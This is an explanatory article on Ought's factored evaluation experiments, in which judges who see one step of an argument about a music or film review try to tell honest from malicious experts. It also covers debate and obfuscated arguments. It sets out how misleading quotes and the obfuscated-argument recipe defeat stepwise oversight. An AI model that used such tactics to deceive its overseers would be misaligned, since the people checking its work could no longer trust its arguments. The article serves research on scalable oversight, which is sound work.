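# Factored evaluation: Ought's experiments in judging arguments one step at a time

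## From splitting the work to splitting the judging: the game of 2019

Factored evaluation is a method for checking the answer to a hard question when no single checker can take in everything the answer depends on. Many people each judge one small piece, and only the experts who supply the answers have read all the material. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tried the method with human participants in 2019. It wanted to know whether people who may each read only a few lines can together tell a true answer from a false one that a better-informed person has written to fool them. Some proposals for overseeing advanced AI depend on this being possible, because they have humans check the work of more capable systems piece by piece.

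Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, described the underlying problem in a June 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. In his example, someone who wears glasses is wondering whether to have laser eye surgery. Plenty of experts could help, but suppose that none of them cares about the person asking, and each tries only to maximise the score that person gives their answer. The score is money for a human expert, or the reward signal used in training for a machine-learning system.

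With a closed task this does little harm, since anyone can see who won a game of Go. Answers to open-ended questions are harder to judge, because the outcome may be ten years away and difficult to interpret even then. The asker also cannot follow the expert's full reasoning, because the expert knows more. Stuhlmüller gave the example of a funder who pays a university to find the best cancer treatment, while the researchers also want to look impressive and collect citations.

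The answers to some questions, though, are easy to check. If the question is which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on eye surgery discuss, the asker can read the posts and see which expert summarised them better. Ought hoped to start with questions like that and work upwards, using trustworthy answers to easy questions to judge the answers to slightly harder ones.

### Factored cognition, amplification and debate

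The general idea behind this is factored cognition, the idea that hard thinking might break down into small, mostly independent tasks for people or machines who do not see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, an introduction to the project, explains it with a thought experiment about what you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You probably couldn't answer a question about the field theory of broken supersymmetry, because you would have no time to learn the physics. But suppose you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. They are as able and motivated as you are and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that you see their replies at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, that adds 10,000 copies, and one more layer adds a million. Nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Ought set out to investigate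 whether tasks that small can produce understanding that takes a student months, which is far from obvious.

A million copies of one person aren't available, so the thought experiment becomes a training method only when a model replaces the copies. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how this could work. A human, H, receives a question and thinks of a helpful subquestion, which the model, X, answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, H puts together an answer to the original question, and X trains to predict that answer directly. At first X's replies are random, so H gets right only what H could have answered alone. X learns those simple answers. H can then leave the simple parts to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X also learns. The cycle repeats, with the human and model together always a little ahead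 of the model alone.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the puzzles, so the results gave no evidence on whether humans can split up the questions people care about, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out. Ought studied that question in experiments with people.

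*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a related method. Two AI systems take turns making short statements for competing answers, and a human judge, who normally sees the whole exchange, picks the winner. The method's central assumption is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that holds up in the debate.

### The switch of March 2019

Ought began with factored generation, splitting up the task itself and combining the partial solutions. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with about 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least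 one to two hours, so participants finished only a few of the questions they tried. In a parallel experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns at a shared puzzle.

These sessions led Ought to add "oracles", participants with full information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least useful for learning about splitting. Ought also came to think that limiting how much people could read and write would work better than limiting their time, because the 90-second clock made everyone frantic.

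In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering questions to splitting up the evaluation of answers. In Ought's example of factored generation, a participant might receive the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and have to return the list. In factored evaluation, someone else has already answered, and the participant has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

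Ought gave four reasons for the switch in its October 2019 progress update. One was that where experts can already produce good answers, rebuilding their skill out of small pieces is wasted effort. This applies especially to machine-learning systems that learn a task as a whole, provided somebody can evaluate their output. Another was that checking is in many cases easier than solving, as with a completed Sudoku. The exceptions matter because Ought's experiments would soon be about critics' opinions, and a one-line summary of an opinion, unlike a Sudoku grid, doesn't contain everything a checker needs.

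The third reason was that any task of interesting complexity needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Oracles could stand in for whole branches, but someone still had to choose which branches to work through in full. Ought considered giving that choice to adversaries, who would win if they found a place where splitting the task failed. Ought observed that this set-up was already close to factored evaluation.

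The last reason concerns training. Factored generation produces demonstrations, and a model that cannot copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of how far off it is. Suppose the correct list of nouns is "dog, park" and two attempts give "dog, parks" and "dog, ran". A judge can compare the attempts and decide which mistake is worse, which the demonstration alone does not establish. Many such comparisons define a reward.

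Stuhlmüller made the same point in terms of amplification. He matched factored generation to amplification by imitation learning, where the model copies what the human-led team does, and factored evaluation to amplification by reinforcement learning, where the team scores the model's outputs and the model is trained to score higher. Christiano and colleagues had used imitation in their tests but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Ought had not ruled out generation, and expected that deployed systems would probably combine it with evaluation or use something else altogether.

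Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the amplification and the debate paper and a donor to Ought, made a public case for the new experiments in July 2019. He called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and Ought repeated the line in its update. He argued that training pushes a system towards a measurable objective, so in the best case the system behaves like an expert rewarded for meeting that objective. It therefore seemed a critical step, he argued, to find an objective that leads such an expert to reveal what it knows. Human experts could stand in for the machines in experiments until the machines were good enough to take part.

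In 2019, language models were not good enough for open-ended work, so Ought needed people to do it. Ought did build a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, that split factual questions into parts, looked the parts up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions in its test set correctly.

### The rules

The experiments required an asker who knows less than the experts, and Ought created that gap artificially by letting the experts read a text that the judge could not. As Ought described it, leaving out a few details, the game went like this:

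1. A judge receives a root question: what does the author of a review in Pitchfork, a music magazine, think of the album under review?
2. Two experts who can read the whole review each propose an answer. One expert is honest and the other malicious, and the judge has to work out which is which.
3. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so never sees the full review.
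4. Before choosing, the judge may ask the experts up to six questions.
5. The experts may lie about everything except quotations. Nobody can fake the words of a quotation or its position in the text.
6. Every question the judge asks starts a new game. The experts give two answers to it, and a different judge, under the same rules, decides which one is honest. A line of questions ends when some judge chooses without asking anything further.

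According to Stuhlmüller, Ought told one expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seems plausible but is clearly wrong to anyone who has read the entire article. Ought rewarded the malicious expert for success but did not reward the honest one, relying for the time being on participants to do the right thing. The game therefore tested whether judges can recognise an honest answer when one is on offer. Testing whether the mechanism would make a purely score-seeking expert honest, the question that opened Stuhlmüller's talk, would have needed a different set-up.

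In an invented round, the review covers a singer's third album. The honest expert answers that the reviewer finds it a letdown after two good records. The malicious expert answers that the reviewer considers it her best work, though a demanding listen. Both answers sound plausible to judge A, who asks which sentence best shows how the album compares with the earlier ones. This question opens a second game, with judge B. The honest expert offers the quotation "Nothing here touches the first two records." The malicious expert offers "She has never sung with this much control." Both sentences are in the review.

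Judge B is unsure and asks what the reviewer writes directly after the line about control. This question starts a third game, with judge C. The honest expert quotes the next sentence, "Control is exactly what ruins it." The malicious expert cannot change or move that sentence, so can only quote another line and hope that judge C ignores its position. Judge C checks the position, picks the honest quotation and asks nothing more. Judge B now knows that the remark about control was a complaint and prefers the line about the first two records. Judge A receives that line and picks the honest answer, though none of the three judges has read more than a few sentences.

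The same round could easily have gone wrong. If judge B had liked the sound of the sentence about control and chosen it without asking, judge A would have received a genuine but misleading quotation, with little reason to doubt it.

Ought ran the game on other texts too. The example in Stuhlmüller's talk used a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One answer was that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge first asked for the best argument for one of the answers, and was told that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat from the material. The judge then asked how strong that argument was. Several questions further down, a judge only had to compare two sets of quotations, one about the material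 being bulletproof and one about the presenters' doubts that it would work for anything as large as an aircraft carrier.

### What the months of play produced

By October 2019, according to Ought, more than 60 participants were putting a total of over 150 hours a week into the experiments, compared with only about 100 hours in all of the second half of 2018. Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. To meet its standard, the judge would have to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. Ought's update does not include a count of the honest expert's wins, so the success rate cannot be compared with that standard. Ought instead reported lessons about why the game was hard to play and to learn from.

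Ought had expected good strategies to emerge on their own once there were rules, feedback and enough people trying to win. Instead, participants found tactics that suited Pitchfork reviews and the particular rules of the game. This was sensible of them, but of little use to Ought, which wanted methods for open-ended questions in general. Ought's own staff also found it difficult to invent a strategy that generalises. They concluded that it takes sustained attention from a few people, preferably with some background in probability and logic.

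Ought did record four strategies that it thought could lead to something better, though it considered none of them sufficient on its own. In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence on each, along with arguments about whose evidence is stronger. In Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences, the judge asks both experts for probabilities about which answer is better and which parts of each answer are likely to mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use to decide, and then follow it. This mostly moves the difficulty elsewhere, since a malicious expert can recommend a bad procedure and another judge then has to recognize that it is bad. Saunders also proposed Factored Justification, and Mati Roy the similar Factored Explanation,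 in which the experts first write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format and the judges then check the two arguments.

Another problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and picked the wrong answer, and such mistakes add up in a tree of judgments. If each judge is right 95% of the time and ten judgments in a row must all be right, the chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ought's remedy was ensembling, which means giving the same piece of work to several people and letting them vote. With three judges on every question, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time, and the chance of ten correct majorities in a row is about 93%, for three times the labour. This calculation assumes that the judges err independently, which is roughly true of careless mistakes but not of mistakes caused by the malicious expert, whose job is to produce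 quotations that mislead everyone for the same reason.

The trees also grew too large, a problem that had helped drive Ought away from factored generation. In what Ought called an extreme example, one game ran for more than two months without any judge settling the root question. It had reached 42 subquestions and 195 separate assignments for 22 participants. A tree reaches 42 subquestions if the first judge asks six and each of the six judges below asks six more, and a third full level would bring the total to 258. An unfinished game could not show whether the players' strategy worked.

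Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The honest expert and the malicious expert agree on a single path down the tree to dispute, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. In a full three-level tree, they dispute at most three of the 258 subquestions.

The justification for such a shortcut comes from debate. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the most damaging reply instead of listing every consideration, so one line of argument can stand for the whole tree of possible ones. This works only if both players choose well. If an honest expert contests the wrong branch, the lie goes unchallenged. In Most Interesting Branch,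 each judge still saw only one step, whereas a debate judge usually sees everything. Ought (2020) later named this as the main difference between its stepwise evaluation and debate.

For the months after October, Ought planned to have its staff design strategies instead of waiting for players to discover them. These would be strategies the staff believed should consistently select the right answer, on other material as well as on reviews, and Ought would test how well participants carried them out. It would start with single-layer trees and add layers only once it had robust results from those. Ought also set up a review board of ten academics to criticise its experimental designs. In the next experiment it reported, Ought dropped the open-ended questioning. An expert wrote out the whole argument in advance as a tree of claims and quotations, and the judges checked it one link at a time.

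## The claim-tree experiment: design and results

Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders and five colleagues. It used human participants and no machine learning. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, wrote in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. The experiment tested a narrower question, whether people who each see only one step of an argument about a film review can together tell if its conclusion is true.

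### Building and judging a claim tree

Each trial began with a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to consider the claim either at least 90% likely or at most 10% likely to be true. This judgment served as the ground truth, so a "false" claim in the results is one that the expert believed to be false.

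The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, by writing subclaims that supported it and picking quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A different expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes to every step. A rebuttal might suggest that the review did not support a subclaim, or that a quote meant something else in context. True claims received rebuttals too, so judges could not infer from the presence of a rebuttal that a claim was false. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, described the experiment in terms of the earlier game. The honest player argues for the true claims, the malicious player argues for the false ones, and in each case the opponent supplies the rebuttals.

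Ought prepared three versions of every claim tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotes for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the root claim and the quotes, and it was the only version in which Ought divided the argument among judges.

Each judge of a depth-2 tree saw only one step and never saw the review. Some judges read one subclaim with at most 200 characters of quotes and 200 of rebuttals, and stated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the root claim with at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, and stated how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Each judge gave a credence from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

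Judges could evaluate each step separately because they were told to assume that its subclaims were true. The judge at the top of the tree did not have to check the subclaims, because other people were doing that. Judges could therefore work on all the steps at the same time, whereas a judge in the earlier game had to wait for the judges below. The experts also fixed the size of the tree in advance, so no trial could grow for months without a verdict. But this meant that judges could not ask for the decisive sentence if neither expert had quoted it.

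Unlike a debater in the method of Irving and colleagues, an expert did not have to pick one point to attack, because Ought's judges covered every step of the tree. Judging every step takes more labour. Ought hoped to reach trees of depth 5 later, and with three subclaims under every claim, such a tree would have 121 steps, each needing several judges.

The experts wrote 51 trees about 51 reviews. Ought analyzed only the 49 trees with at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. At depth 2 the 49 trees had 207 steps, an average of 4.2 per tree, with one step at the top and a little over three subclaims.

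Participants made 2,722 judgments: 1,552 of depth-2 steps (about 7.5 per step), 344 of depth-1 trees (about seven per tree), and 826 of bare root claims (about 17 per claim). Ought printed 18.86 for the last average, apparently a slip for 16.86. No participant saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of the same tree.

### From credences to a verdict

Ought had to choose two numbers to turn several credences per step into one verdict per tree. One is the ensembling percentile, which sets how far up the ranked list of credences a step's score falls. A low percentile gives more weight to sceptical judges. In Ought's example, four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the 25th percentile is 17.5%. There are three gaps between the four credences, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the score lies three quarters of the way from 10% to 20%. The 50th percentile is the median, here 25%.

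The other number is the threshold, the score a step had to exceed for Ought to call it valid. Under the weakest-link rule, Ought accepted a tree only if every step in it was valid. The rationale is that an argument for a false claim must contain at least one flaw, either a false subclaim or a set of subclaims that does not establish the root claim, and the judges need to find only one.

An invented tree shows how the pieces fit together. The root claim is that the reviewer thinks the lead actress rescues a weak script. One subclaim is that the reviewer praises her acting, and the other is that the reviewer finds the script weak. Four judges rate each step:

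| Step | Credences (%) | 25th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes to "praises her acting" | 70, 80, 90, 95 | 77.5 | 85 |
| Quotes to "finds the script weak" | 30, 40, 75, 85 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Subclaims to root claim | 60, 80, 85, 90 | 75 | 82.5 |

With a threshold of 50%, taking the 25th percentile of the judges' responses makes the step about the script fail, and the whole tree fails with it. Taking the median of the same responses makes every step pass, so the verdict is "true".

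The weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score, however many doubtful steps a tree contains. Suppose a tree has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of being sound. The chance that all five are sound is 0.8^5, or about 33%, yet the tree passes at any threshold below 80%. The rule therefore favours arguments with a little doubt at every step over arguments with one step that somebody finds implausible.

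### Results at each depth

The depth-0 judgments tested whether participants could guess the answers without any evidence, for instance because the false claims sounded odd. They could not. The median credence was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between "true" and "false", they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. That is below half, but random guessing would get 20 or fewer right about 8% of the time.

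For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Ought put precision first because it cared most about avoiding false positives, which are false claims that get through. The search produced these results:

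| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The baseline is about 51%, the accuracy of answering "false" every time, because slightly more than half of the claims were false. At depth 2 the method got 34 of 49 trees right, nine more than the baseline. Most of its correct verdicts were rejections of false claims. It accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

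The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 shows that a few quotes from a review help people judge a claim about it, as one would expect. The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 is more relevant to factored evaluation, because a depth-1 tree has only one step, while a depth-2 tree splits the argument among people who cannot see each other's part. At depth 2, people accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought wrote that its results do not show whether the two depths differ significantly, and listed the comparison with deeper trees among the most interesting follow-up work.

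Even this small difference is between slightly different sets of trees. Ought stated that it had restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but only the depth-2 column adds up to 49. The depth-0 and depth-1 columns each add up to 51, with one extra true tree and one extra false tree. This discrepancy of two trees is as large as the difference between the depth-1 and depth-2 results.

### How much depends on the settings

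Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand based on past work, but decided that the new set-up was too different for the comparison to be helpful. The figures in the table are therefore the best Ought could get from these judgments, and the same settings might do worse on new reviews.

The depth-0 column shows how misleading such fitting can be. Judges who knew nothing about the reviews reached a precision of 1.0 because the search found a setting at which only two claims passed, and both happened to be true. Two claims drawn at random from the 51 would both be true about 24% of the time, even without a search.

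The depth-2 result is harder to explain by luck. Accepting 11 of the 49 trees at random would yield ten or more true ones only about twice in a thousand attempts. But whole-number percentiles and thresholds allow roughly 10,000 settings. Neighbouring settings mostly give the same verdicts, so searching through them amounts to far fewer than 10,000 separate attempts, but certainly more than one.

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias in studies of screening tests, which also require choosing a cut-off score. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled data on 44,503 people and drew 1,000 simulated studies of 100 people each. The best cut-off was 8 points for the whole pool but ranged from 2 to 21 across the simulated studies. Choosing the cut-off from each study's own data overstated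 sensitivity, the medical name for recall, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. When the cut-off was fixed at 8 in advance, the average error was under one percentage point.

We can't assume the bias was the same size in Ought's experiment. Only about 10% of the people in the pool had depression, while about half of Ought's claims were true, and Levis and colleagues picked cut-offs by a different criterion. Ought's bias was probably in the same direction, though, and Ought had fewer cases and two numbers to adjust instead of one.

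Ought itself called the method brittle and gave three settings to illustrate this. The counts here follow from the rates that Ought reported for the 49 depth-2 trees:

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
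| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At the 25th percentile with a 50% threshold, a setting someone might pick in advance as reasonably cautious, two in five accepted claims were false. (When Ought reviewed the errors at this setting one by one, it counted nine false positives, not eight, which would make precision slightly worse.) Using the median judge with a 75% threshold gave 55% accuracy, only two trees better than always answering "false". Ought also mapped accuracy and precision across the whole range of settings and found few good combinations.

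A very low score was still good evidence that something was wrong. Using the 25th percentile, Ought found that nine of the 25 false trees contained a step scoring below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true trees. But rejecting only those ten trees would mean accepting the other 16 false claims. Raising the threshold to 50% would catch seven or eight more of them but also reject 11 true claims. In that middle range, the score of a tree's weakest step was almost no help in judging whether the root claim was true.

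### One sceptic in thirty-two

The best setting at depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile lies just above the lowest of them, so a step fails if a single judge gives it a credence of about 20% or less, whatever the others think. If one step fails, the whole tree fails. The average tree received about 32 judgments, and one very sceptical judgment was enough to reject the claim. The invented tree about the actress would pass, since its lowest credence is 30%. It would fail if a fifth judge rated the praise for her acting at 10%, even if the other four rated it at 70% or more.

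This is far from the original purpose of ensembling. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) described it as a way to stop a malicious expert from winning through a judge's careless mistake. Giving every judge a veto achieves that, because one gullible judge cannot get a false claim accepted. But it also lets one careless sceptic reject a true claim, and each added judge makes that more likely.

A rough calculation shows how much the rule's results depend on the number of judgments. Suppose that every judgment on a true tree has the same small, independent chance of being a veto. For 42% of true trees to survive 32 judgments, that chance must be about 2.7%, since 0.973^32 is about 0.42. One in 25 false trees survived, which implies a chance of roughly 10%. So vetoes were more than three times as common on false trees. But if Ought had collected twice as many judgments per step and kept the same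 setting, recall would have fallen from 42% to about 17%. Larger trees would also lower recall, so Ought would have had to find new settings for each tree size and number of judges.

Such a low percentile worked best because of how the judges behaved. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors around a rough consensus, but judges who saw the same claim and quotes often gave wildly different credences. Although they rated true claims higher than false ones on average, they leaned towards "true" overall. For most steps the average credence was above 50%, even where the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging would therefore have let more false claims through, and a low percentile partly corrects for this lean.

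The lean seems to come from the arguments, because the median credence for false claims was exactly 50% when participants saw no evidence. A few well-chosen quotes apparently made a false claim more believable, even with rebuttals printed next to them. The experts who wrote the false claims had read the review and, understandably, thought the claims more obviously false than the judges did.

Shah advised against reading too much into the low accuracy at depth 2, because film reviews may be an unusually murky subject and the method could do better where answers are clearer. Ought suggested starting with something as simple as arguments about arithmetic. In a comment on Evans's post, Wei Dai wrote that he didn't find the experiments very conclusive. Some true claims received very high credences from nearly every judge, but Ought saw no false claims that the judges rejected as unanimously.

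## Where step-by-step judging went wrong

To find out why its method failed, Ought reviewed the depth-2 trees with wrong verdicts, using the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives (one more than its published rates imply) and 12 false negatives, which are true claims that the method rejected.

### False claims that got through

In eight of the nine false positives, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ought also blamed overly complex steps in eight of the nine, and seven had both problems.

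One false root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two phrases from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as other remarks in the review suggest, including one that a member of the group has graduated from college. But a judge who saw only the two quoted phrases would reasonably think the activists were teenagers.

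Ought found that many false claims had a probability above 0.6 given the short quote alone, but below 0.1 given the whole review. Rebuttals could contain only 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the correction depended on remarks scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Quoting one of those remarks doesn't help much. Moving a reader from 60% to 10% takes evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 13.5, from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against. If five independent remarks contribute equally to that shift, each shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.7, so a rebuttal quoting one of them lowers the judge's credence only from 60% to about 47%. More careful judges would not fix this, because 47% is the right answer to the question they were given.

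Careful judges could have done better with a claim about a review of a film banned in China. The root claim was that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement reached a global audience despite the ban. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. These subclaims don't establish the root claim, though they seem to, because the reviewer could be excited for some other reason. In fact, the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history.

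The judge of the top step had all the information needed to notice the gap but overlooked it. The rebutting expert had read the review but could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotes and no sentence in the review states what the argument left out. A quote praising the film's artistry would not have settled the matter either, since a reviewer can be glad about both the art and the politics.

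### True claims that failed

Mistakes by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially to eight of the 12 false negatives. Experts picked quotes that were too weak, wrote ambiguous claims, or wrote subclaims more specific than the argument needed. Under the weakest-link rule, one such mistake is enough to get a true claim rejected. For example, an expert might support the root claim that a reviewer likes the acting with the subclaim that the reviewer calls it the best of the year. If the reviewer only calls it very good, the tree fails.

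Six false negatives involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. Ought quoted a paragraph from one review that describes Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. An expert can't convey that to a judge by showing only 200 characters of it, which is the most the rules allow.

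Ought saw this as a fundamental limitation of small trees. It is hard to tell how much the limitation mattered here, because Ought also listed mistakes by the trees' authors as a cause in five of the six trees with indirect evidence. On review, Ought decided that the root claim was not necessarily false in three of the false positives, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the false negatives. The right answer was therefore doubtful in eight of the 21 verdicts counted as wrong, even though the expert had been at least 90% sure of it.

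### Remedies that Ought did not test

Ought's most interesting proposal was to let experts write rebuttals as claims, each with its own supporting quotes and its own rebuttal. For the banned film, the rebutting expert could have written that the reviewer was glad about the art and not the politics. This would give judges less protection, because an expert who can't fake a quote can still write a false rebuttal to a true claim, so judges would have to check the rebuttals as well.

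Ought also proposed simplifying the steps, training judges (for example, in reading figurative language), having several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree on it, and giving the experts more feedback. It proposed deeper trees for indirect evidence. It had not tried any of these remedies and wrote that it couldn't be confident they would work.

### Flaws in the design

Ought also published a list of the experiment's faults. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the root claims and the trees. They may have chosen claims that suited the method, or argued less skilfully for false claims than for true ones. In either case, the method would do worse against someone determined to deceive the judges.

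Ought had also told these experts to choose claims that depth-2 trees support best, so most of the claims were only a short inference away from the text. The results may not hold for claims that need longer reasoning. Ought replied that such mediocre performance suggests it had not happened to choose an unusually convenient set of claims. That is fair, but it doesn't make the results more informative about harder claims.

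The slight advantage of depth 2 over depth 1 might come from extra reading rather than from dividing up the argument. A judge at the top of a depth-2 tree could read up to 600 characters, including rebuttals, while a depth-1 judge could read only 400, though part of the difference was standard wording that carried no information.

Judges were also supposed to see only one step, but Ought had few participants, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided this when it could, asked participants whether they had already learned something about the tree, and excluded their judgments if they had, but participants may not always have noticed. Someone who had seen three steps of a four-step tree had seen most of the argument, so their judgment is poor evidence of how people judge when they see only a fragment.

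Finally, Ought did not register a plan for the experiment in advance. It fitted its settings afterwards, let the number of judgments per step vary, and slightly changed the judges' instructions during the experiment, though it thought the new instructions made no meaningful difference. Without a registered plan, readers can't check whether choices made during the experiment made the figures look better, so the error analysis is more useful for understanding how judging fails than for estimating how often it does.

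### Would larger trees help?

Making steps simpler and treating indirect evidence more fully both require larger trees. Ought expected to settle more claims reliably with a depth-5 tree than with a depth-2 tree, and hoped eventually to evaluate claims about entire collections of books.

A true claim survives only if judges pass every step in its tree. Suppose judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others. A sound tree of four steps then survives 66% of the time (0.9^4), and one of 30 steps only 4% of the time. For a sound 30-step tree to survive 66% of the time, judges would have to pass 98.6% of sound steps. In Ought's experiments, half of the true trees survived at the setting used for the error analysis, which corresponds to a pass rate of only about 85% per step for trees averaging 4.2 steps.

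Smaller steps should be easier to judge, so each step might pass more often as trees grow. But replacing a step that passes 90% of the time with two smaller ones helps only if each of those passes more than about 95% of the time. Ought's data can't show whether this happens, because its experiments never went beyond depth 2.

Debate avoids much of this problem. If judges look only at the step that an opponent challenges, a sound argument of 30 steps has to pass one or two judgments instead of 30. But the opponent must know which step to challenge.

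### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that opponents often do not know which steps of an argument are wrong. They had run debates between people about physics problems. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano fixed a series of flaws in the rules but found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

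They gave a recipe from formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to prove a false statement, F. The debater picks some statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C, which produces four claims with exactly one false among them. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and each has only about a 3% chance of being the false one.

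A judge who knows no more than the debaters would give each of those claims a credence of about 97%. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, the argument would pass at any threshold below that, even though its conclusion is certainly false.

Honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, though nobody has published them. An honest debater can prove that the factors exist with a test for prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is wrong, but an opponent who could always tell which could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to know which. Barnes and Christiano granted that a judge might see through this trick, but considered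 their physics arguments harder to tell apart.

Those physics debates also suggest that honest arguments get large. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the lowest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws at random, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They expected the same limit to apply to amplification.

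Their evidence came from a small number of problems, and they had not systematically checked whether other physicists could find the flaws. Obfuscation did not cause Ought's false positives, since Ought's trees were small and judges inspected every step. The expert who rebutted the claim about the banned film could see the flaw but could not express it, whereas no expert can see the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

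### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and how the subclaims depend on one another. The prover then picks one subclaim and predicts whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the debate continues until a human judges the last one directly. In each round, the prover gains points if its prediction is right and loses points if it is wrong.

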